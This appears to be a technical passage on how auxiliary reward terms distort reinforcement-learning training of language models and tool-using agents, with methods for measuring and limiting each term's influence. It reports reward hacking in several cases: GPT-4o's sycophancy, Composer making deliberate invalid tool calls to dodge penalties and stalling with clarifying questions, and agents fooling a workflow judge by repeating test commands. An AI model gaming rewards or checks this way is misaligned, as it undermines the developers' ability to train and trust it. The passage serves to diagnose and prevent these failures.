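| | Goblins | GPT-4o sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended scope of the reward | The Nerdy personality | ChatGPT's general behavior |
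| Detection | Word counts in November 2025, cause found after GPT-5.4 | User feedback and monitoring within days |
| Harm | Distracting metaphors | Flattery and support for harmful impulses |
| Repair | New training data and rewards, plus a prompt instruction | A prompt change, then a full rollback |

The Nerdy reward affected conversations it was never meant to cover. The feedback reward did not spread beyond its intended setting, since OpenAI was trying to improve the default personality, but it had too much influence within that setting.

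Standard tests missed both problems. Before the GPT-4o release, the model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it anyway. If users enjoyed being agreed with, the user test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

The goblins were harder to detect because they were rare and depended on context. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users had noticed creature words for at least a year. Even so, people looking for them could miss them. Before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin mode 24 hours later* reported an hour of tests on several GPT models. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The post cited such results as evidence against a training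 artifact, but the habit turned out to be one. It mainly appeared in metaphors, so asking for an animal was a poor test. Ten samples were also too few, since a habit that appears in 1% of responses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of them.

GPT-4o's sycophancy posed a greater risk to users than the goblins, which were mostly an annoyance. OpenAI acknowledged that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. A more harmful habit than the goblins could be dangerous if it spread in the same way.

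GPT-4o was simpler to repair because an earlier version without the problem was available. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release. Retiring the Nerdy personality immediately reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, but could not remove them from GPT-5.5 or its training data.

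### A language nobody chose to reward

Training can also change the language a model answers in, even without a reward for language. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. The training tasks covered mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions.

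On XQuAD-Indic, a test of answering questions from passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 36.5 to 17.2, but rose from 67.2 to 78.9 on the English version of the test. Related measurements of language varied between test runs, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

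One possible cause was that the graders accepted English field names and other machine-readable text, which made English an easy way to earn the reward. Among rollouts for the same prompt, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average than those in Indic scripts. The gap was about 0.25 for structured outputs and workplace tools, but almost zero for mathematics. Including very short answers reduced the overall gap to 0.066. The rollouts also differed in correctness and length, so this association does not isolate the effect of script.

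When one team trained a model only on Indic data and rewarded only answers in Indic languages, the model began answering English prompts in Indic scripts. The final recipe made 9.9% of the prompts English to prevent this and gave the language reward a weight of 0.3. It improved scores on Indic tasks, but on one translated instruction-following test, the share of answers in the correct script fell from 95.1% to 84.6%. The recipe also changed several other things, so we cannot attribute either result to the language reward.

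Raj and colleagues also showed how effectively one model can pass a behavior to another. Later training against a judge model cut their model's XQuAD-Indic F1 score from 50.4 to 17.7. They then trained the damaged model to match the earlier version's token probabilities, with no task reward, and its score recovered to 47.1 after 20 steps. Token probabilities carry more information than the written responses in OpenAI's fine-tuning data, so training on such responses may transfer habits more slowly.

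## Efficiency and behavior rewards in agents that use tools

Style rewards apply to what a model writes, but an agent's designers also care about what it does before it answers. A search agent must decide whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. Every call takes time and money, yet a reward for the final answer scores all these decisions with a single number. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds hardly changes the final reward.

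Agents trained only on the final answer can search too much or too little. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes that such methods typically only cap the number of tool calls per rollout. Other designers add reward terms for cost, number of turns, valid calls, evidence or parallel work, and the number of terms grows quickly. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) sums four equally weighted rewards, for correctness, format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity reward encourages parallel calls and varied combinations of tools. A wrong answer can earn up to 2 points from format and diversity, more than the 1 point added for a correct answer.

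### Cheap ways to earn each reward

| Reward term | Intended behavior | Cheap way to score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | Fewer wasted calls | Answer from memory |
| Number of turns | Faster work | Stop before checking the result |
| Valid calls | Calls that the software can run | Make only simple calls, or none |
| Coverage of expected calls | Completing every step | Make many extra calls |
| Grounding | Answers based on evidence | Copy any phrase from a retrieved page |
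| Parallel work | Splitting up large tasks | Start helpers with nothing useful to do |

Designers often add one reward term to correct a flaw in another. *Synthesize and Reward* rewards an agent for covering the tool calls in a reference solution. Extra calls can raise this score but never lower it, because each is another chance of a match, so the method also penalizes calls beyond a budget.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this kind of exploit tool-call hacking. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model helps judge whether an agent followed a good workflow, such as repeatedly fixing a program and retrying. An agent can mislead that judge by running the same test command several times. The designers therefore added automatic checks that can subtract a point for such a step but never add one. The agent can still avoid the penalty by doing less.

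Leaving bad rollouts out of training can also create a loophole. Cursor's *real time rl for composer* reports that the developers originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Their model, Composer, learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Training never reinforced these calls directly, because a discarded example produces no update. Presumably it made failed attempts with valid calls less likely, which made invalid calls more likely. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

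A penalty for using tools can discourage useful calls. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, criticize a design that multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 1 − p if the agent used any tool. They argue that this punishes the agent for searching even when it has to. But on a question it cannot answer from memory, a successful search still earns more than a wrong answer. The penalty does more harm on questions that the agent can sometimes answer unaided. If it is right with probability g from memory and a after searching, searching earns more only when

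a(1 − p) > g

If p is 0.1, an agent that is right half the time from memory would have to be right more than 55.6% of the time after searching for the search to increase its expected reward.

Yan and colleagues instead give the model 0.2 points for choosing correctly between searching and answering directly. A question counts as needing a search if, before training, the model failed it in all eight attempts without tools. About 65.5% of their questions met this criterion. This rewards necessary searches, but any tool call on such a question earns the 0.2 points, even if the query is poor.

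### Verma's search agent

Verma provides a detailed account of an agent whose reward rose while its accuracy fell. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and it answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma trained it with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Rewarding correctness alone had left the agent behind Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters, so Verma used a sum of five terms:

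| Term | What it measured | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (reward) | F1, the overlap between the answer and the correct one | Wrong answers |
| Grounding (reward) | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages | Guessing from memory |
| Cost (penalty) | Number of tool calls or turns | Excessive searching |
| Redundancy (penalty) | Similarity between queries | Repeated searches |
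| Action validity (penalty) | Malformed tool calls | Calls the software cannot read |

Correctness had a weight of 1. All the other terms applied whether or not the answer was right. The training score and the accuracy on held-out questions soon moved apart:

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
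| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Responses growing until the length limit cut them off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Bad | Same failure after Verma doubled the length limit |

Verma writes that the agent searches a lot, but the table shows about one query per question at step 1,000. A single query also fits the reward better, because it incurs little penalty and cannot repeat an earlier one. The grounding term compares the answer with the retrieved passages, so a wrong name copied from a passage can still score well.

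Some made-up numbers show how the total can rise as correctness falls. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.2, each search costs 0.05, and a repeated query costs another 0.05:

| | Three searches, one repeated | One search |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Grounding | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Cost | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Redundancy | −0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Searching once lowers F1 by a fifth but raises the total reward by about 40%. Although none of the extra terms is large, three of them reward this shortcut.

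### What Verma's run can show

The run shows that a training score can look healthy while accuracy falls, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Verma gives the weights of the four added terms only as symbols, so they may not have been small. The timeline also doesn't split the training score by term.

The main reward could explain part of the gap, because training used F1 and the evaluation used exact match. In one sample log entry, an answer that names the right city in a full sentence gets an F1 of 0.31 and an exact-match score of 0. The drop in accuracy may also include a lot of noise. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If the averages come from six datasets of that size, the 6.9-point drop is about 1.7 standard errors.

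Doubling the length limit showed that the limit was not the root cause of the collapse. Verma concludes that the cause was the structure of the reward, in which each term adds to the total regardless of the others. But in a later comparison, another run with a plain sum did not collapse, though it did worse than the version with Verma's gate, which scales the behavioral terms by correctness. A plain sum may therefore lower accuracy without causing a collapse, and something else probably contributed to the failure at step 1,302.

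Verma also planned to remove the terms one at a time. The run without the grounding term ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost term at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy term had not started. The evidence comes from one small model on one kind of task, and it doesn't show which term caused the damage.

### Too many searches, or none

Removing the behavioral terms did not solve the problem. With F1 as the only reward, Verma's agent made far more searches than it needed, many nearly identical, and its accuracy did not improve. The run collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Verma suggests that an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches drifts upward unless a penalty opposes it. Under the covariance formula, even a slight positive correlation between searching and answering correctly increases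 searching, although no term rewards it.

The same kind of reward can also eliminate searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) trained the searcher in a team of agents on the outcome alone and tested it on 1,000 fixed questions:

| Step | Runs that searched | Runs that gave an answer | Exact match, all runs | Exact match, answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8% | 64.8% | 27.0% | 41.7% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 78.8% | 30.9% | 39.2% |
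| 300 | 99.5% | 49.9% | 26.0% | 52.1% |
| 400 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| 500 | 0% | 99.5% | 19.2% | 19.3% |

At step 300, half the runs never produced an answer, but about 52% of those that did were correct. At step 400, nearly every run produced an answer, and 22% were correct. An agent that skips the search is less accurate but much more likely to finish, like the video agent that guessed instead of risking a format error. The higher chance of finishing can only partly explain the change, because exact match over all runs also fell. *MultiAgent-OPD* does not isolate which training choice caused it.

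Rewarding intermediate steps does not reliably keep an agent searching either. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), an agent that looked up facts in a knowledge graph dropped from 3.0 to 1.0 tool calls per question within 50 training steps. Performance rose and then collapsed across four random seeds.

*OpenReward* (2025) reports both failures with one model, a judge that uses tools to gather evidence before it scores long pieces of work. The judge searched too little when training rewarded only its final judgment, and too much when training rewarded tool use even when the judgment was wrong.

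### Composer 2

Cursor trained its commercial coding agent with many auxiliary rewards and reported no comparable loss of accuracy. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published in March 2026, lists rewards for coding style and communication, as well as penalties for poor tool calls. One penalty applies when the agent creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished.

The developers watched for new behaviors during training and occasionally added rewards in response. At one point the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also stopped using its tools for reading, editing and searching files, and used only the terminal. The report does not attribute either behavior to a particular reward. Either could have come from an auxiliary term, the main reward or habits the model already had.

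Composer 2 also has a length penalty, which is meant to make the agent quick on easy requests without discouraging it from working longer on hard ones:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, and k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. Effort is a weighted combination of the tokens in the agent's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2 at an effort of 3 and 18 at an effort of 99, so 33 times the effort brings only 9 times the penalty. One more unit of effort adds about 0.5 to the penalty at an effort of 3 and about 0.1 at an effort of 99.

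Halving effort can still earn more reward on hard tasks than on easy ones. With the same settings, going from 99 to 49.5 lowers the penalty by about 5.8 points, while going from 3 to 1.5 lowers it by about 0.8. The reduction is about 7 times as large on the hard task, compared with 33 times under a linear penalty. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes log(1 + kx)/k, and halving a large effort lowers the penalty by about the same amount however hard the task is.

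According to the report, length penalties like this taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Average performance and the best result from several attempts both improved over training, so the auxiliary terms did not dominate at the expense of the main goal. Cursor's decision not to divide by the group's spread may have helped, but the report includes no test of how much.

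Rewarding a whole rollout is also an imprecise way to correct a single bad tool call. For Composer 2.5, the developers inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. They then trained the model, without the hint, to match the token probabilities it produced with the hint. This trains the specific behavior directly, without a larger penalty on the whole rollout.

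### Kimi K2.5's parallel agents

Moonshot AI rewarded parallel work directly and then phased the reward out. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent, the orchestrator, that can divide a task among subagents. Training updates only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents frozen. Its reward is

R = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where r_perf scores the result of the task. The second term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. Without this encouragement it can settle into doing everything itself, which Kimi Team call serial collapse.

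The orchestrator can earn the parallelism reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and added r_finish, which rewards completed subtasks, to prevent it. r_finish discourages the orchestrator from starting subagents that can't finish, but a subagent with a trivial and useless job could still earn it.

The developers lowered both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the final policy would optimize only the result of the task. Kimi's announcement describes this as encouraging parallelism early and gradually shifting the focus to task success. The timing of such a change can be critical, since one of the Dark Room agents collapsed even though its auxiliary weight fell gradually to zero.

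The developers also encouraged the orchestrator to work in parallel in a way that did not depend on the auxiliary rewards. They wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits on steps and tool calls. Dividing the work makes success on these tasks more likely, so the main reward can sustain the behavior after the auxiliary rewards are gone.

The limit applies to critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents and each takes 10 steps, the total is 11 critical steps instead of 31. Splitting the same 30 steps into 28, 1 and 1 gives 29, so an uneven division saves little. A fourth subagent that does nothing useful for 10 steps adds no critical steps, so the measure neither rewards nor penalizes needless subagents.

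Accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. On broad search tasks, the system achieved an item-level F1 of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. These results compare several agents with one, so they do not show how much either auxiliary reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds that the public material lacks the optimizer, data and ablation details needed to reproduce the method. It describes r_parallel as rewarding a real gain in speed, whereas Kimi Team describe it as rewarding the creation of subagents. A reward for real speed gains would be harder to earn by creating needless subagents.

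## Measuring each term's real influence during training

Verma's search agent lost accuracy under a reward with five terms, and Verma could not tell which term was responsible. Much of the information needed to find out takes almost no extra work to collect, because the training software already computes every score. Comparing outputs and testing the model on new tasks takes more work, and retraining it with a changed reward takes the most.

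### What to log

GRPO works on the total reward, so developers need to save each term's score before the software adds the scores together. The log should include each term's average and standard deviation within groups.

Common training libraries record some of this. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for an open-source library, lists the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the spread of the weighted total, and the fraction of samples from groups with no spread. It does not specify whether each function's standard deviation is calculated within groups. A standard deviation across the whole batch would include differences between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

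The count of groups with no spread in reward can also mislead. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the opposite quantity, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. When correctness is the only reward, either figure shows how many groups have answers that are all correct or all wrong. Neither figure shows this when the total reward includes a length penalty, because lengths almost always differ. The count of groups with no spread could then be near zero even if every answer in the batch is correct.

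Developers should count the groups in which every response gets the same main reward, then subtract the number in which every response gets the same total reward. The result is the number of groups in which auxiliary terms supply the whole update.

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), a guide to training diffusion models, treats a no-spread fraction that stays above 0.5 as a sign that the reward has saturated or the tasks are the wrong difficulty. The average spread usually starts to fall earlier, so it gives more warning. With several reward terms, both figures are most informative for the main reward.

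All-correct and all-fail groups need separate counts because they call for different responses. Early in training, more than half of the groups in *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) failed completely. That fraction gradually declined, while all-correct groups persisted throughout. Hu and colleagues, who trained the agents that operate phones, plotted each group's average reward against its spread. After training, the low-spread groups were most concentrated near an average reward of 1.

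In the Dark Room experiments, Wang found that the fraction of all-fail groups climbed to 100% before collapse but fell to about 25% in the baseline and the run without the division.

### Calculating the effective share

A term's spread does not fully determine its influence, because terms can reinforce or oppose one another. The effective share accounts for this. For term k, with weight w_k and score r_k, it is

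share_k = w_k Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R)

where the covariance and variance are taken over one group. This equals the average, over the group's rollouts, of the advantage multiplied by the piece of it that belongs to term k. The shares add up to 1 because the weighted terms add up to R:

Σ w_k Cov(r_k, R) = Cov(R, R) = Var(R)

Test designers use the same formula to measure how much each section of an exam matters. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, gives an example in which multiple-choice questions supply 60% of the points and written questions 40%. The multiple-choice section accounts for 58% of the variance in test takers' true scores but only 32% of the error variance, so most of the error comes from the written questions. A noisy reward model could similarly supply a modest part of the useful signal and most of the noise.

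Paruolo (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, found that stated weights hardly ever matched measured importance in five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables.

Differences in scale between reward terms are a common cause of the mismatch. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's advantage correlates more strongly with terms that have higher variance. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four rollouts and three rewards added together. The third reward's variance is 14.17, or 91.1% of the summed reward's variance of 15.55. Its covariances with the other two raise its effective share to 93.3%, leaving 3.3% for each of the others.

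A share can also be negative. Suppose a search agent gets 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.3 for searching:

| Rollouts | Correctness | Search cost | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that search | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | +1 |
| Two that do not | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The variance of the total is 0.1225. Correctness has a covariance of 0.175 with the total, for a share of 143%, and the search cost has a covariance of −0.0525, for a share of −43%. The negative share means the update favors rollouts that do worse on that term. Here the update makes searching more common, which is what a designer would want if searching produces correct answers.

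A negative share for correctness would be a much more serious sign, because the update would then make wrong answers more likely.

### A batch at 95% accuracy

A term's share of a whole batch depends on how much each group contributes. Bian and colleagues point out that when rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to G, the number of rollouts, in every group that contains both. The same is true of any reward that varies within the group. All such groups therefore contribute equally, and the term's share of the batch is the unweighted average of its shares in those groups.

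Suppose a policy answers every prompt correctly 95% of the time and receives a length penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Each group has eight rollouts of 900 to 1,250 tokens, and length is unrelated to correctness:

| Correct answers in the group | Fraction of groups | Sum of squared advantages | Length term's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.3% | 8 | 100% |
| 7 | 27.9% | 8 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 5.1% | 8 | 0.0007% |
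| 5 or fewer | 0.6% | 8 | About 0.0006% |

The average is about 66%, which matches the earlier estimate from the fraction of unanimous groups. A correlation between length and correctness hardly changes this. If the only wrong answer in a group is also the longest, the length term's share of that group rises from 0.001% to 0.2%.

Without the division, groups with more variance count for more. The batch share is the sum of the covariances across all groups divided by the sum of the variances.

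The calculation of each term's share of the spread should use the same pool of values as the training software. In the Dark Room experiments, the software pooled individual steps, so shares calculated from whole rollouts would have been wrong. Wang notes that the software could have recorded each term's share of the pooled spread, but the runs logged only batch averages.

The effective share measures the size of a term's contribution to the advantages, but not whether the resulting parameter changes point in the same direction. If 100 groups push the parameters in the same direction, their combined push is 100 times that of one group, compared with about 10 times if the directions are unrelated. A length penalty pushes in a similar direction on most prompts, so its share can understate its influence.

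Developers can measure each term's influence by calculating the parameter update separately for that term's part of the advantage. This requires an extra backward pass for each term, so it makes more sense to do it occasionally than at every step.

### Comparing matched outputs

Effective shares show which reward terms are driving training, but not which features of the output those terms favor. A matched-output audit can reveal a preference that nobody intended. For each prompt, the developer splits the rollouts into those with a feature, such as a particular word, and those without it, then compares the two groups' average scores on each reward term. The comparison has to be within a prompt because some prompts naturally produce both the word and high scores.

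OpenAI used this method, with help from its coding tool Codex, to trace the source of ChatGPT's goblin mentions. OpenAI does not say how many datasets its 76.2% figure for the Nerdy reward is based on, but the smallest number that fits is 21, with 16 favoring the creature words. If the reward were equally likely to favor or disfavor those words in each dataset, 16 or more of the 21 would favor them about 1.3% of the time. Such a result is more likely if the audit covered many rewards and OpenAI picked out the most extreme one.

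The score difference also predicts how fast a feature will spread. If a fraction q of rollouts has the feature and their total reward is higher by d on average, q grows at a rate of q(1 − q)d without the division, as in the earlier choice between guessing and acting. For a rare feature, this is close to qd, so its relative growth rate is about d, almost regardless of how rare it is. A word in one response out of 1,000 can therefore become common if training continues long enough. Detecting the preference early takes a lot of data, because only about 0.8% of groups of eight would contain the word. An audit of 100,000 groups would find about 800 in which responses with and without it can be compared.

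Creature words may also accompany a playful style that the reward was meant to favor. To separate the two effects, a developer can replace the word with a neutral one and rescore the response. If the score drops, the reward favors the word itself.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes similar tests with pairs of responses that differ in length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy or repetition. One of the two reward models tested penalized confident wording and the other rewarded it. This result is weak because the test used only two pairs for confidence. Nadaf suggests using 10 to 30 times as many examples.

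### Behavior the reward does not score

Some changes don't show up in any reward term, so developers need measurements from outside the reward. The most important is accuracy on held-out problems, which should span several levels of difficulty. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, only one of the runs with a fixed brevity bonus stayed accurate on MATH-500, and it lost 22 points on harder problems.

Length should also be broken down by difficulty, because a length penalty that removes padding should shorten easy answers without cutting the work that hard problems need. Bian and colleagues report response lengths at five difficulty levels for this reason.

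Bian and colleagues also counted words that often signal hesitation or a change of approach, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". On AIME 2024, training reduced these words by 85% and the number of reasoning steps by 59%. They conclude that training removed mostly repetitive backtracking. But *DLER* found that such words can also begin useful lines of reasoning, so the counts are hard to interpret without accuracy results.

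Combining accuracy and length into one number can hide a loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024, the larger of the two models in *TRiMS* went from 51.7% accuracy with 10,689 tokens to 49.6% with 1,531. Accuracy per thousand tokens rose almost sevenfold while accuracy fell by two points. A drop that small could be noise on a 30-problem exam, but the ratio would still have risen even if accuracy had fallen by half.

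Counting an agent's calls to each tool would reveal a change like the one in Composer 2, which at one point used only the terminal. Developers can also track word frequencies inside and outside the setting where a style reward applies, though rare words require large samples. With 20,000 responses from each checkpoint, an increase from 20 mentions to 40 would be hard to explain by chance. With 1,000 responses, the same doubling would be from one mention to two, which could easily be chance.

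Testing on held-out problems does not expose a flaw in the reward if the evaluation has the same flaw. In simple training setups, the same function often extracts the answer from a response, computes the reward and reports the accuracy. Suppose this function accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it. The policy can then earn more reward by mentioning more numbers, and the reported accuracy rises too, even on new problems.

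A separate grader that identifies the final answer would catch this. Developers can check both graders against a few hundred responses that people have labeled. They should also use the same sampling settings in training evaluations and the final test. A model's single most likely answer and its randomly sampled answers can differ in accuracy, so switching between them may account for part of the apparent change.

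### The Dark Room early-warning rule

Wang combined several of these measurements into a rule that warns of collapse. It raises an alarm when all three of these conditions have been met during a run:

| Measurement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entropy, or how varied the policy's choices are | Has declined |
| Accuracy of the agent's predictions | At least 0.95 |
| Episode length | At least 95% of the maximum |

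Entropy alone gave false alarms. In one healthy run it fell to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding, and in another it reached 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then tested the rule once on 14 others. The rule detected all three collapses caused by the prediction reward, 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell permanently to almost zero. It also raised an alarm on one of the 11 runs that had looked healthy during training. That run later scored below the average baseline on a larger evaluation, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

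Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is. Wang did not apply it to several runs that collapsed later, and had based it partly on observations from two of the 11 healthy runs. It also does not cover the collapses caused by the separate supervised loss, where episodes did not reach their maximum length.

The shortest notice might have come too late to save the run. In the main 4-billion-parameter run, success began to decline about 40 steps before it reached zero, and collapsed policies did not recover. Developers who use such a rule should keep earlier checkpoints so they can return to one from before the decline.

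The thresholds are specific to these experiments. The auxiliary reward here was for prediction accuracy, so a developer using a different reward would need to track what that reward measures. With a length penalty, the warning sign would be very short responses rather than episodes that run to the limit.

### Changing the reward and training again

Removing a term with a large effective share may change nothing. In the search example, the cost has a share of −43%, but without it the totals would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would still be +1, +1, −1 and −1. The cost has no effect on that group's update because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

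Nadaf found a similar gap inside reward models. The final score is a sum of contributions from a model's layers, so each part's contribution is easy to calculate. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping each part's internal activity between a better and a worse response. The two rankings did not agree, with average correlations of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

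In one case, the last layers contributed most to the score, but swapping their activity had almost no effect. Nadaf explains that other parts of the network can compensate. The comparison used only one pair of responses for each of three categories, and it concerns parts of a network rather than terms in a sum, but it is still a good reason to test a reward term's effect directly.

The cheapest direct test uses saved rollouts. A developer can recompute their advantages with the term's weight halved or set to zero and see how much they change. This takes no training, but it cannot show how the policy's later rollouts would differ. For that, the developer has to train with the changed reward and compare the results:

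| With half the weight | With zero weight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The term has little effect, or the main reward produces the same behavior |
| No change | Clear change | The term matters, but its weight does not control it |
| Some change | Larger change | The weight works as intended |

If a term has a large effective share and halving it doesn't change the result, this is a warning that the designer has lost control of its strength, not a sign that the term is too small to matter. In the batch at 95% accuracy, halving the length penalty leaves its share at about 66%, while setting the penalty to zero removes it completely.

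In the Dark Room experiments, cutting the weight of the prediction reward to a tenth did not prevent collapse. But when Wang halved the weight of the supervised loss, which bypasses the division, a setup that had collapsed at full weight reached 65.1% success.

Reducing a term's weight can also fail to help because the KL penalty is very weak or the run is long. Recomputing the advantages with the smaller weight helps distinguish these cases from the effect of the division. If the advantages change in proportion to the weight, the division is not canceling the reduction.

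A developer can test why the term does harm by replacing it with random noise that has the same spread within each group. Shuffling the term's scores among the group's rollouts produces such noise. It disturbs the advantages as much as the term did but gives the policy nothing to exploit. In Wang's single runs, noise of the same variance did roughly half as much damage as the real prediction reward, so the rest of the damage depends on what the reward taught the agent to do.

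Measuring smaller effects requires repeated runs. Wang's three baseline runs differed only in their random seed but ended with success rates of 39.1%, 49.5% and 51.6%. A ten-point difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance.

A collapsed policy may not recover after a harmful term is removed, so removing the term too late could make it look harmless. The comparison run should start from the beginning of training or from a checkpoint saved before performance began to fall.

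## Reward designs and normalizations that keep a small term small

If a small term supplies most of the training signal, a designer can change the reward, how training turns rewards into advantages, or which groups it trains on. Most remedies remove only one cause of the problem.

### Gating

With gating, a rollout receives the auxiliary reward only if it meets the main goal, so the policy can't gain easy reward by giving up on correctness. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the total rewards are zero and the group produces no update.

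Liu and colleagues added a gate to their length experiment on DeepSeek-R1-7B, so that a response earned the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if it was also correct. They trained with GRPO and with GDPO, their method that normalizes each reward separately:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
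| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model on AIME. Under GRPO, the gate improved the AIME score, but scores on three other benchmarks fell by about one point each, so the average did not change.

In a group where every correct answer is within the limit, the gated length reward is identical to the correctness reward, so it pushes only toward correct answers. This probably explains why correctness dipped only slightly at the start of these runs. The gate also made the length reward's weight a usable control. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses, which it had not done reliably without the gate.

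But a gate does nothing in a group whose answers are all correct, because every response passes it. For groups of eight with a small length penalty, these are the fractions in which length supplies the whole update:

| Accuracy on the prompt | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% | 66% |

The gate removes the problem on hard prompts and leaves it untouched on easy ones. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report results that fit this pattern. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a gated penalty from Arora and Zanette, which compares each correct answer's length with the group's average. After 800 steps:

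| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 60.5% | 1,265 |

A penalty that could never exceed 0.01 lowered the score on the easier benchmark by 11 points and left the score on the harder one unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty's formula, which divides by the spread of lengths and so becomes very steep when lengths are similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a group of 16 with one wrong answer, a penalty of 0.01 changes an advantage by about 0.04 at most. If the run kept its all-correct groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards would have scaled the penalty up to the size of an ordinary advantage in those groups, and easy problems produce the most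 of them.

### A gate for graded scores

When the main reward is a graded score, the gate can open gradually. Verma rebuilt the search agent's reward this way, with F1 as the measure of correctness:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (auxiliary terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. The multiplier on the auxiliary terms is therefore 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Since σ varies little, multiplying by F1 alone would have much the same effect.

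In the made-up search example, the plain sum gave 0.45 to a single search with an F1 of 0.32 and 0.32 to three searches with an F1 of 0.40. If we treat each case as a single rollout, the gate changes the totals to 0.34 and 0.38, so the more accurate rollout gets the higher reward.

Verma also tried replacing the gate, which opens as F1 rises, with a constant. This did worst of the four changes to the reward's structure, which included removing the gate and removing all the auxiliary terms.

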